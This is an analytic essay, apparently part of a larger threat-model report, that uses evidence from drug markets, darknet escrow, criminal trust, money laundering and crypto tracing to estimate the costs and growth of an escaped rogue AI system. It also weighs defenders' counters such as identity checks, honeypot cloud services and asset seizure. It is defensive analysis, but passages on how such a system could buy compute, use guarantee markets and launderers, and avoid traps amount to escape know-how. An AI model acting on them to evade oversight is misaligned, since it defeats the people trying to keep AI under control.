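Cocaine costs about 150 times as much on the street as on the farm, but prohibition may not explain all of the difference. Miron, an economist, pointed out in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003) that many legal crops also become far more expensive on their way to the customer. Miron divided the retail price of several products by the farm price of the raw material in them:

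| Product | Retail price divided by farm price |
|---|---|
| Heroin | 844 |
| Beer in a bar | 556 |
| Hot chocolate in a coffee bar | 441 |
| Cocaine | 262 |
| Espresso drink | 126–148 |
| Cigarettes | 30 |
| Ground coffee from a shop | 3–3.5 |

How much prohibition raises the price of cocaine depends on which legal product cocaine would resemble. The black-market price is about 80 times the legal price if people would buy legal cocaine the way they buy ground coffee, but only about twice the legal price if they would buy it the way they buy espresso. For heroin, the black-market price is hundreds of times the legal price under the ground coffee comparison and about six times under the espresso comparison.

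Miron thought the truth probably lay between the high and low estimates, but he found espresso a plausible model because people buy illegal drugs in small, ready-to-use amounts. That seems to give the low estimate too much credit, because the price of an espresso covers a café's rent and staff, while a pharmacy could keep a year's supply of cocaine on one shelf.

Miron's other method avoids this problem by comparing legal and illegal prices of the same drug. American hospitals and laboratories buy small amounts of cocaine legally, and they paid roughly the street price. However, a single company made all the country's legal bulk cocaine, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration had found that European prices were only 13% to 22% of American ones. After correcting for the monopoly, Miron concluded that street cocaine cost about four times as much as it would in a competitive legal market.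 A similar calculation for heroin, which needed more assumptions, gave a multiple of 19.

Miron's final estimates were that cocaine sells on the black market for 2 to 4 times what it would cost if it were legal, and heroin for 6 to 19 times. Earlier research had put the multiple at 10 to 40 for cocaine and in the hundreds for heroin.

One reason for the lower estimates is that illegal sellers avoid some expenses. Miron calculated that taxes, regulation and advertising roughly double the price of legal goods, so avoiding them offsets much of the cost of evading the police. A rogue system would not pay taxes either, which the earlier growth example left out. A 25% tax on the legal firm's profit would cut its growth from 15% a month to about 11%, still twice the rate of the fastest hidden operator.

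### Why tougher enforcement adds so little

Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the evidence on whether enforcing an existing drug ban more strictly raises prices. They accepted that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels. But they found little evidence that a greater risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further, even at the level of the trade that the police target. The studies were few, used many different measures and all had serious problems, so the effect could exist undetected.

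In the United States, the prices of cocaine and heroin fell by about 80% between 1980 and 2000, while the number of people in prison for drug offences rose tenfold, according to Reuter and Caulkins. Harsher punishment may still have had some effect, though a small one for such a large increase in imprisonment. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004) estimated that it made cocaine 12% to 14% more expensive between 1985 and 1996 than it would otherwise have been.

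Prices have also fallen recently in Europe. GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) reports that a kilogram of cocaine cost €15,000 to €16,000 in Belgium and the Netherlands in 2025, down from around €25,000 or more a few years earlier. Traffickers had adapted to seizures by dividing their cargo into smaller shipments and kept up the total supply.

Several things could explain why extra enforcement has so little effect. When a market grows faster than enforcement, the risk per kilogram falls. If sales grow tenfold and enforcement fivefold, each kilogram is half as likely to lead to an arrest. Dealers may also be slow to notice that the risks have changed, because a dealer who underestimates the chance of prison appears to make a profit until he is arrested. And basic enforcement already forces everyone to hide, work in small groups and avoid expensive equipment, so doubling it cannot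 impose those burdens again.

Enforcement can work better when it targets a few important suppliers. The price of methamphetamine in California tripled after the US government restricted ephedrine, one of its ingredients, in 1995, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*. But Caulkins and Reuter note that after most such shocks, prices return to normal within a year or two as suppliers find replacements. Advanced AI chips should be harder to replace than ephedrine, because very few companies can make them.

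New markets may be another exception. Pollack and Reuter suggest that enforcement works best before buyers and sellers have found each other, although such successes are hard to study because the market never appears. Caulkins and Reuter add that smugglers face the most risk the first few times they try a route.

### What this means for efforts against rogue AI systems

If illegal computing works like the drug trade, the first basic measures against it will cause most of the increase in prices. Requiring identity checks at the main cloud providers could push a rogue system towards more expensive middlemen, while doubling the number of inspectors afterwards might hardly change what it pays. Defenders should therefore be wary of assuming that more spending will keep raising a rogue system's costs.

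Drug policy tries to suppress a market, while defenders against rogue AI want to stop particular operators. Caulkins and Reuter cite an estimate that street sellers of cocaine and heroin spent about a fifth of their time in prison. Drug prices hardly changed, because other sellers replaced them, but the enforcement was very effective against individual dealers. Similarly, extra effort against a rogue system may raise the loss rate *h* in the growth formula even if it leaves the price multiple *m* unchanged.

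The number of operators also affects how much attention each one gets from investigators. About a million Americans sold cocaine each year in the 1990s, far more than the police could pursue. A handful of escaped AI systems would each get much more attention. Defenders would lose this advantage if escapes became common, or if human criminals ran so many similar agents that investigators could not tell which ones were rogue.

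### Why stolen digital goods can be cheap

A thief can sell a stolen password from another continent without shipping anything physical. The thief therefore faces much less danger from police and armed rivals than a street dealer does, and compensation for such dangers makes up most of cocaine's price.

Many illegal digital goods are very cheap. In a 2008 report on the underground economy, Symantec found sellers advertising stolen card details for $0.10 to $25 each and bank account logins for $10 to $1,000. Other criminals sell access to infected computers. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) found that they charged $100 to $180 to install a program on 1,000 computers in the most popular countries, and as little as $7 in the least popular. At those prices, $1,000 would buy access to at least 5,500 machines, though few home computers could run a capable AI model.

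Work that takes skill costs more. Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019), in *Hack for Hire*, posed as customers and found services offering to break into a chosen email account for roughly $100 to $500. That year, Zerodium, which bought software flaws to resell to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner clicking on anything. Zerodium traded openly, so that price reflected the rarity of the flaw rather than illegality. These figures predate AI agents that can break into servers by themselves. Such agents should make these services cheaper.

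### Whether the cheap listings are real

The computer scientists Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued in their 2009 paper, *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, that many of these low prices are misleading. The sellers in Symantec's data claimed that the bank accounts they offered held almost $40,000 on average. Anyone who could easily withdraw that money would do so instead of selling the login for $1,000 or less. So either the money is very hard to withdraw without getting caught, or the seller is cheating.

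Buyers on the open chat channels that Herley and Florêncio discussed could not tell good logins from worthless ones, so they would pay only a low price. Honest sellers then had little reason to offer anything valuable there, and the share of cheats rose. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for bad used cars. Herley and Florêncio concluded that the profitable trade happens within gangs whose members know each other, and that public listings mainly attract beginners and the people who cheat them.

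The true price of an unreliable good is its listed price divided by the share of purchases that work. If four out of five logins are useless, a working login costs $50 at a listed price of $10, plus the time spent testing the others. Drug prices can be adjusted for purity in the same way. Cocaine that sold on the street for $78,000 per kilogram was only 64% pure, so the price of a pure kilogram was $122,000.

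Some evidence supports the argument about cheating. Mirian and colleagues asked 27 hacking services to attack invented victims, and only five did. But cheap digital goods are sometimes real. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, typically for about four cents each. Sellers can create such accounts automatically and buyers can check immediately whether they work, so listings for them are more believable than listings for bank accounts with large balances.

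### Values for the illicit premium

Illegality does not always raise prices. Reuter and Caulkins report that illegal bookmakers charge about the same as legal ones. Smugglers who sell ordinary branded cigarettes can undercut legal shops and still make a profit because they don't pay the tax. *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes* reports that this trade makes up an estimated 60% to 70% of the world's illegal cigarette market.

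The most relevant markup for a rogue AI system is the one on smuggled chips. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that smuggled servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors were selling in China for about 50% more than similar servers cost in the United States. An escaped AI system would probably pay more than these buyers because it would be a less attractive customer.

| Good or service | Illegal price as a multiple of the legal price | Main uncertainty |
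|---|---|---|
| Heroin, retail | 6–19 | Older estimates reach the hundreds |
| Cocaine, retail | 2–4 | Older estimates are 10–40 |
| Hired labour in the drug trade | about 2 | Miron compares it with the minimum wage |
| Smuggled AI servers | about 1.5 | One country, with tolerant authorities |
| Gambling | about 1 | Light enforcement |
| Untaxed cigarettes | below 1 | Depends on the local tax |
| Infected computers | far below 1 | Owners may soon remove the intruder |
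| Stolen cards and bank logins | no legal equivalent | Many listings may be fraudulent |

It is therefore reasonable to assume that a rogue system that pays for its computing power pays between 1 and 2 times the legal price. With the losses assumed in the earlier example, a hidden operator without income from crime grows by 5.5% a month at the legal price, stops growing at about 1.46 times that price, and shrinks by more than 3% a month at twice that price.

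## Trust and betrayal where no court enforces agreements

A low price is worth little if the seller delivers nothing and the buyer cannot sue. Criminals have found substitutes for the courts, and some of these support markets worth billions of dollars. All the substitutes use up resources, and police have learned to exploit several of them.

### Why illegal firms stay small

Peter Reuter studied illegal gambling and loansharking in New York by examining police files and confiscated records and interviewing informants. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), he concluded that most of the businesses were small, many did not last long, and they competed with each other. American officials in the 1970s had believed that the Mafia controlled these businesses through violence. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it couldn't find and coerce all of its competitors.

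Reuter explained in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985) that courts will not enforce an illegal firm's contracts, police can seize its property, and everyone who works for it risks prison. Police also tend to let a minor offender go in return for evidence against a more important one, so any employee who knows enough has an incentive to inform on the boss.

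An owner can reduce this danger by paying well, making threats, hiring relatives or telling employees very little. For example, a heroin wholesaler might have the workers who dilute the drug wait in a café every Thursday, and only then tell them where to go that evening. But splitting workers into small, separate groups is inefficient. Threats also raise wages, because a boss who punishes suspected informers will sometimes punish innocent people, and employees want extra pay for that risk. Good workers are also hard to find. One undercover policeman who worked in an illegal lottery said he was promoted quickly because he turned up on time.

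Outside money is just as hard to get. No reputable auditor will check an illegal firm's accounts, and one who did could easily inform on the firm. A lender cannot ask a court to seize the borrower's property, and may lose everything if the borrower goes to prison. Careful criminals cannot prove that they are careful, so they face the same high rates as reckless ones and stop borrowing, as in the market for lemons. Reuter thought the lack of credit might be the main reason illegal firms stay small. Credit matters less in heroin importing, where one successful deal may double a dealer's capital.

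An illegal firm also rarely outlives its founder, because customers are loyal to the person they deal with and a competitor can copy the firm's brand name without being sued. The firm can therefore grow only while its founder is alive and free.

A rogue AI system would not die of old age, but it would have the same trouble borrowing.

### What criminals use instead of courts

The sociologist Diego Gambetta, who studies how criminals come to trust each other, describes southern Italy in *Mafia* (2000) as a place where people had failed for centuries to cooperate even when everyone would have gained. He argues in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that mafiosi profited from this distrust by selling protection. A cattle breeder told him that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so they both paid a third man a percentage to guarantee the sale. The guarantor's income depends on distrust,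 so he has little reason to help buyers and sellers do without him.

The guarantor's threats have to be believable. According to Aziani, Reuter holds that force takes the place of contract law where the state does not settle disputes. Violence is expensive and attracts police, so a reputation for it is valuable partly because it reduces the need to use violence.

Hostages are another substitute for courts. An Italian state witness said in 1992 that Colombian cocaine suppliers used to send family members to Europe to guarantee their promises, while their Calabrian partners sent people to Colombia. Relatives can serve as hostages even if they stay at home, because a cheated partner knows where to find them.

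Criminals can also make themselves vulnerable to each other by sharing evidence of their crimes. Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, tested this idea on police recordings of phone calls by a Camorra clan near Naples and a Russian mafia group in Rome. Shared knowledge of violence predicted cooperation better than kinship did, even in the Camorra clan, according to Washington Monthly's *how violence is a source of trust* (2013).

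*Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) reports an experiment with 186 students in Bologna. Pairs of students decided whether to join a venture, which the researchers compare to a robbery. If either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss decided who held the loot. Sharing it gave each student €6.50, while keeping it gave the holder €8.50 and cost the other €1. If both students plan to keep the loot, each can expect (€8.50 − €1)/2, or €3.75, so they do better to stay out.

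After eight rounds, students who had chosen to cheat at least three times were labelled "hawks" and the rest "doves". In some later rounds, a player who knew that a partner was a hawk could pay €0.50 to fine that partner €4. A hawk who ran off with the loot and was fined would end up with €4.50, less than the €6.50 from sharing.

Hawks mostly cheated each other without the fine, but when it was in place, hawks who had both chosen to reveal their labels cooperated about as often as doves did. Most hawks hid their labels, though, and they did so more often when revealing them could lead to a fine. Experienced criminals may be quicker than students to see the advantage of confessing.

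Confessions bind partners only if the police act on tips but seldom discover crimes by themselves. If the police are likely to find out anyway, the threat to tell them is a weak deterrent. An arrested partner may also talk in return for a lighter sentence. A rogue AI system could confess by telling a partner where it runs, but this would bind the system only if losing those machines would set it back, and a system with copies elsewhere might lose little.

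### Escrow and ratings on darknet markets

Darknet markets combine a guarantor with a reputation system, and researchers can measure how well this works because any user can read the listings and reviews. On Silk Road, a drug market that opened in 2011, buyers paid the site in bitcoin, and it held the money in escrow until they confirmed that the package had arrived. The site then paid the seller and kept a commission. Buyers rated each purchase, and staff settled disputes.

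In *Traveling the Silk Road* (2013), Nicolas Christin estimated that sellers on Silk Road took in about $1.2 million a month in 2012, of which the site earned $92,000, just under 8%. Almost 98% of ratings were positive. Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2019), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, studied more than 1.5 million sales on several sites and also found few bad ratings, but sellers who received them lost sales and were more likely to leave the market. Sellers can buy fake reviews, so ratings probably make the trade look more honest than it is, but markets full of fraud would probably not have kept so many customers.

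In *Reputation in the Internet Black Market*, Hardy and Norgaard (2016) analysed cannabis listings and found that sellers with better reputations charged higher prices. Newcomers have to accept lower prices until they accumulate ratings, so a seller who adopts a new identity for safety has to start again at those lower prices.

Few sellers on anonymous online markets become large. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) followed 16 markets for more than two years. About 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 of goods, and only 35 sold more than $1 million. The top 1% made about half of all sales. Reputation therefore lets a few sellers grow far larger than the rest, but a business with sales of $1 million over two years would still be small in most legal trades.

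Escrow protects buyers from sellers but lets the site's operators rob both. In an exit scam, they close the market and keep the money they hold. If payments stayed in escrow for two weeks on average, Silk Road's operators would have held about $600,000 in 2012, equal to six and a half months of commission. Operators who expect the police to arrive within that time would make more by stealing the money. Operators of a growing market have more reason to wait, although the amount they could steal grows too.

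The following list shows how nine well-known markets ended:

| Market | Years active | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 2011–2013 | Police |
| Silk Road 2.0 | 2013–2014 | Police |
| Agora | 2013–2015 | Closed voluntarily |
| Evolution | 2014–2015 | Exit scam, about $12 million |
| AlphaBay | 2014–2017 | Police |
| Dream Market | 2013–2019 | Closed voluntarily |
| Wall Street Market | 2016–2019 | Exit scam, about $11 million, then arrests |
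| Empire | 2018–2020 | Exit scam, about $30 million |
| Hydra | 2015–2022 | Police |

Police ended four of the nine markets on the list, and exit scams ended three. The list probably overstates the role of the police, because they concentrate on large markets, and it certainly overstates how long markets last. *Drugs and the Darknet* (2017), by the EU's drugs agency and Europol, found that more than 100 markets lasted just over eight months on average.

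These figures allow a rough estimate of what betrayal costs a seller. If a market closes every eight months and the seller loses two weeks of sales each time, the loss is about 6% of income. An 8% commission brings the total to 14%. The earlier growth examples assumed that a hidden operator lost 30% of its income to laundering and fraud together, so about half of that is left for laundering. A careful seller could lose less by choosing larger markets and withdrawing money quickly.

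The trade as a whole has survived these closures. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 unexpected closures and found that users quickly moved to other markets, usually the largest one left. To prevent exit scams, the buyer, the seller and the market can each hold a key to the payment, with any two needed to release it, so the operators cannot take the money alone. Many human users found this too complicated. An AI system should be able to manage it, but would still have to find partners who would use it.

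### Huione Guarantee and its successors

The largest illegal markets now operate on the messaging service Telegram. On a "guarantee marketplace", each merchant pays a deposit to the operator, who can use it to compensate cheated customers. The merchants sell stolen data, fake investment websites and money laundering, mostly to gangs that run online scams.

RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* reports that Huione Guarantee, which opened in 2021, handled at least $31 billion. AlphaBay handled about $1 billion and Silk Road $216 million. Huione Guarantee belonged to a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family. Its promises must have been more believable than an anonymous website's, since customers knew who was behind it and the owners had other businesses to protect.

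In May 2025, the US Treasury moved to cut the conglomerate off from American banks, and Telegram banned thousands of the market's channels. Huione said the market would close and encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee. Huione had bought 30% of Tudou the previous December, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). The ban did little lasting damage to the trade. TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* found that transactions through the conglomerate's payment company, Huione Pay, rose by 50% and then settled about 10% above their earlier level.

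Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. In April, the conglomerate's chairman, Li Xiong, was extradited to China. In June, American authorities seized a cloud account used to help run Huione Guarantee, as the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026) describes.

Xinbi Guarantee then became the largest of these markets. Telegram had banned its channels in May 2025 too, but Xinbi opened new ones. Telegram later decided to tolerate such markets, saying they helped Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. Xinbi prepared for another ban by moving merchants to a separate messaging app and launching its own payment app, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*.

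On 9 September 2026, the United States sanctioned Xinbi and announced the seizure of its Telegram channels and $52.8 million in cryptocurrency. The marketplace had more than 4,600 vendors and had handled at least $24 billion, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). The money seized was about a day and a half of trade at the $35 million a day that RUSI reported. Losing the channels and facing sanctions may hurt Xinbi more. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but to find this very difficult.

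The vendors are less exposed than the markets. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) describes Tajin Group, a Chinese-speaking fraud gang that left one market in April 2026 and opened on Xinbi around May. The markets let a vendor use only one of them at a time, and Tajin complied. This rule makes expulsion more damaging, which gives vendors another reason to deal honestly with their customers.

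A rogue AI system could sell on a market like this without revealing that it was an AI, but an operator who found out could keep the system's deposit.

### How police exploit distrust

Police can pose as the partners that criminals need. When Reuter was writing, marijuana importers hired independent pilots instead of employing their own, so American drug agents set up fake air-transport companies.

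The largest operation of this kind involved a phone called Anom. In 2018, American police shut down Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. A man who had sold such phones was developing Anom, and he offered it to the FBI in the hope of a shorter sentence. According to an FBI court filing, the bureau also paid him $120,000 plus expenses. The police secretly received a copy of every message sent on an Anom phone.

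The informant began with distributors who already trusted him, and they sold the phones to criminals who trusted them. The closure of a rival service, Sky Global, in March 2021 also helped, and the number of active Anom phones rose from about 3,000 to 9,000. By June 2021, the police had supplied more than 12,000 phones to over 300 criminal groups and collected 27 million messages. Europol reported more than 800 arrests and the seizure of over 8 tonnes of cocaine and $48 million in cash and cryptocurrencies.

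The police had to respect legal limits throughout. The FBI did not read messages from phones in the United States, and it relied on another country's court order to collect the rest. The operation ended when that order expired.

Defenders could use the same method against a rogue AI system by opening a cloud service that accepts cryptocurrency and asks for no identification. A system that rented machines there would give the defenders its location and a copy of its weights. Even a few traps would make honest black-market sellers less useful, because a cautious system would have to test each seller before trusting it with anything important. But a system that used many sellers for small jobs might lose only one copy to a trap.

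### Why some mafias last

If distrust keeps criminal groups small and short-lived, long-lived mafias need an explanation. *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (Reuter and Paoli, 2020) identifies five that have existed for at least a century: the Sicilian and American Cosa Nostras, the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. At their peaks, the triads had more than 230,000 members and the yakuza more than 180,000, although not all triad members were criminals.

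These organisations have formal rules, ruling bodies and ways to settle disputes. Rituals and lifelong membership create something like family ties among unrelated members. Most of the organisations began where the state was weak or absent, and they offered security and justice to non-members. In return, they gained some public acceptance and sometimes shared power with local officials. Their age also makes their threats more credible, because people expect them to last long enough to carry them out.

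Money and violence alone have not had the same effect. Colombian and Mexican drug syndicates became rich and extremely violent but proved fragile when governments pursued them aggressively. Most had no formal structure or clear line between members and outsiders. Reuter and Paoli think the Primeiro Comando da Capital, which began as a group of prisoners in São Paulo protecting each other, comes closer to a traditional mafia. It has formal rules and runs an alternative justice system in parts of Brazil.

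The mafias show that illegality does not always keep an organisation small. This is only a limited problem for Reuter's account of illegal firms, because a mafia consists of many units and rarely tries to control how its members make money, so it resembles a government more than a company. Huione Guarantee was also large because it served thousands of separate merchants, and it had powerful friends. A new rogue AI system would lack the mafias' long history and public acceptance, so it could not easily copy their solution.

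### Betrayal by partners and by members

Partners can deliver bad goods, refuse to repay a loan, disappear with a deposit or turn out to be police officers. Ransomware gangs have cheated their affiliates in similar ways. Escrow, ratings and hostages help because each side has its own interests and expects to keep whatever it can take from the other.

Members of an organisation can steal from it, avoid work, inform on their leaders or try to replace them. Escrow does little to prevent this, so leaders rely on pay, threats, family ties and secrecy. They can avoid some of these risks by using independent suppliers instead of employees, but an arrested supplier can inform on several customers, while an employee may have only one employer to inform on.

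Copies of an AI model that shared the same goals might avoid most problems with each other, but they would still need protection from everyone else they traded with.

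## How financial rules and cryptocurrency tracing limit illicit money

In the earlier growth examples, a hidden operator loses 30% of its income. Market commissions and dishonest partners could account for about half of that loss. The other half depends on the cost of turning illicit income into money that ordinary businesses will accept.

Textbooks divide money laundering into three stages: criminals put the money into the financial system, move it around to hide its origin, and then spend it as if they had earned it lawfully. Small operators can often skip most of this. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a study for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) estimated that 92% of cocaine wholesalers' profits were available for laundering, but only 46% of retailers'. The dealers spent the rest. A small rogue AI system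 that spent everything it earned on rented GPUs would resemble a retail dealer, and laundering would become a serious expense only as it grew.

Anti-money-laundering rules in most countries follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Banks may not keep anonymous accounts. They must check who their customers are, keep records for at least five years and report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit. Governments publish sanctions lists of people and companies that banks must refuse to deal with. When investigators find criminal money, a court can freeze it and later confiscate it.

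Banks that neglect these duties can face large penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) describes a man who coordinated a $653 million laundering conspiracy and bribed bank employees. The case contributed to an action against TD Bank, which pleaded guilty to failings in its controls and agreed to pay more than $3 billion. In June 2025, the US Treasury named three Mexican financial institutions as money-laundering concerns, and all three later ceased operations. The risk of such consequences gives banks good reason to close a suspicious account without waiting for proof. A rogue system using a false identity could therefore lose its account long before anyone realised the customer was an AI.

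### How much criminal money governments recover

The best-known estimate is that governments seize about 0.2% of the money that criminals launder. Pietschmann and Walker combined earlier studies to put the world's criminal proceeds at $2.1 trillion in 2009, with $1.6 trillion of that available for laundering. The US State Department had counted about $3.1 billion in seizures from laundering cases in 38 countries, more than 80% of it in North America. Dividing the seizures by $1.6 trillion gives 0.2%. For comparison, authorities seized more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine.

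Neither number in that division is reliable. The estimate of laundered money ranges from $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion, and many countries do not report what they seize. CND Blog's *CND thematic discussions session 4* (2023) describes a UN meeting where UNODC officials repeated that the share was below 1% and said that reporting countries had frozen or confiscated an average of $12.8 million each in a year. If all 193 UN members matched that average, the total would be about $2.5 billion, but the countries that report may not be typical.

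European figures are higher. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) surveyed the agencies that trace criminal assets and estimated that EU authorities froze €2.4 billion a year between 2010 and 2014 and ultimately confiscated €1.2 billion a year. These sums were 2.2% and 1.1% of the estimated €110 billion generated by illicit markets in the EU. Europol lacked complete totals, so it averaged the agencies' figures and scaled them up using the size of the EU economy.

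Europol's estimate of the frozen share is probably too low because it leaves the highest and lowest figures out of each year's average. The highest figure each year was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, so in every year a single agency reported freezing more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. If those reports are right, including them would raise the frozen share to about 8%. Confiscations usually come three to six years after the seizure, and some frozen money goes back to victims or suspects.

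Later European estimates are also uncertain. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) cites a confiscation rate of about 2%. But Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* describes an EU report that found no fully reliable data on criminal proceeds. The report put the yearly profits of nine criminal markets at anywhere from €92 billion to €188 billion, a range wide enough to double or halve any recovery rate based on it. An EU directive adopted in 2024 lets authorities seize wealth that its owner cannot explain, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*, so the rate may rise.

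Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the harshest assessment, calling the whole system perhaps the world's least effective policy experiment. Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol admits that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive. The $3 billion figure also nearly matches the sum Pietschmann and Walker used nine years earlier, so the two estimates may not be independent.

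Recovery rates alone cannot justify scrapping the main anti-money-laundering laws. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded from Pol's figures that governments should do so. But the laws are also meant to prevent crime, and Pol's complaint is partly that nobody has measured whether they do. A criminal who pays a launderer, waits months for the money or gives up on a scheme is worse off even if the police recover nothing.

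Low recovery rates may also be a poor predictor of how much money could be recovered from a rogue AI system. Police who catch a trafficker can count the case as a success without finding the money. Defenders could not imprison a rogue system, so they would have more reason to concentrate on its funds and machines.

### What launderers charge

Launderers' fees vary widely. According to a US indictment cited by the law firm Paul, Weiss in *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, Chinese laundering networks charge 0.5% to 2%, while traditional launderers charge 5% to 10% or more. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes a Maryland man who received money from fraud victims, usually kept 20% or more, and passed the rest to the fraudsters.

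The Chinese networks charge little because Chinese buyers of dollars cover most of their costs. China limits its citizens to converting about $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and many want more. According to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, the networks take dollars from Mexican drug cartels and sell them at a high price to these buyers. The cartels first sought outside help because Mexico had limited dollar deposits at its banks, so controls meant to restrict the movement of money in both countries helped create a cheap laundering service.

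According to the Congressional Research Service, these networks sometimes also reimburse their clients if thieves or police take the money. A launderer who offers this guarantee for a 2% fee cannot expect to lose much more than 2% of the money, unless the Chinese buyers' fees cover the difference. The low fee is therefore some evidence that seizures are rare, though this trade is unusual in being subsidized by the buyers' fees.

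Between 2020 and 2024, American banks reported $312 billion in suspicious transactions that might involve these networks. FinCEN found the reports by searching for certain keywords and customers with Chinese passports, then removing false matches. The total covers transactions that banks found suspicious, so it is not an estimate of how much money was laundered.

The fees make a large difference to growth. The following table uses the earlier example of a hidden operator that pays 1.3 times the legal price and loses 2% of its machines a month. It assumes that commissions and dishonest partners take 14% of income, as on the darknet markets, and that the launderer takes a share of the rest.

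| Laundering fee | Total share of income lost (*f*) | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 16% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 23% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 31% | 1.2% |

Laundering takes little of a rogue system's money at the lowest fees, and most of the loss comes from high fees. A new rogue system with no reputation would be more likely to pay what the Maryland man charged than what a cartel pays.

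### How investigators trace cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency wallet consists of cryptographic keys. Its owner uses a public key to generate an address for receiving money and the matching private key to authorise payments from that address. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that is hard to alter. The ledger shows addresses and amounts but no names.

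Tracing begins with clustering, or grouping addresses that probably have the same owner. If a bitcoin payment draws on three addresses, whoever made it probably holds the private keys to all three. Investigators then look for an address in the cluster that they can link to a name. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues traded with exchanges, shops and gambling sites to learn which addresses these businesses used. Clustering let them extend about a thousand such labels to more than a million addresses.

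Investigators tracing cryptocurrency usually learn who owns it from exchanges, the companies that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An exchange that follows know-your-customer rules can tell the police who owns the account that received the traced funds. Some exchanges ignore these rules or operate where nobody enforces them, and they may refuse to identify the owner.

When several people combine their payments into one, clustering can wrongly merge the holdings of strangers. Errors also accumulate along a trail. If a trail has ten links and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Investigators therefore look for other evidence, such as login records or messages, before they accuse anyone.

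Roman Sterlingov was tried in Washington for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed users' coins to hide their origin, and his lawyers challenged the cryptocurrency tracing used against him. An investigator from Chainalysis, whose software the prosecution relied on, said she knew of no scientific study that established the software's accuracy. The judge still found the tracing reliable enough for the jury to hear alongside other evidence, though the ruling did not establish the software's error rate. The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024.

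Cryptocurrency tracers revise their totals as they identify more addresses, which shows how much they missed at first. Chainalysis originally found that illicit addresses had received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised that figure to $46.1 billion, so the first count had captured just over half of the known total. The company later raised its 2024 figure too, from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. Because the ledger keeps payments permanently, one that looks safe today may lead investigators to its sender in two years.

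### How much illicit cryptocurrency there is

Two tracing companies, Chainalysis and its competitor TRM Labs, published similar totals for illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* and crypto.news' *Illicit crypto flows hit $154B as sanctions drive record on-chain activity* report Chainalysis' figures. TRM Labs published its own in *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* (2026) and *Crypto crime* (2026).

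| | Chainalysis | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit cryptocurrency received in 2025 | at least $154 billion | $158 billion |
| Share of all activity | below 1% | 1.2% of the volume it could attribute |
| Volume of A7A5, a token backed by Russian roubles | more than $93.3 billion | $72 billion |

The totals agree, but the amounts they include for a single token differ by at least $21 billion. Most of the money has little to do with ordinary crime. In TRM's data, A7A5 and a related group of Russian-linked wallets account for $111 billion, or about 70% of the total. Much of the rise since 2024 reflects new sanctions on large Russian-linked businesses and better identification of their addresses. These figures count payments, so the same money can be counted each time it moves.

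Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). But the US Treasury still considers laundering through cryptocurrency to be well below laundering through ordinary money.

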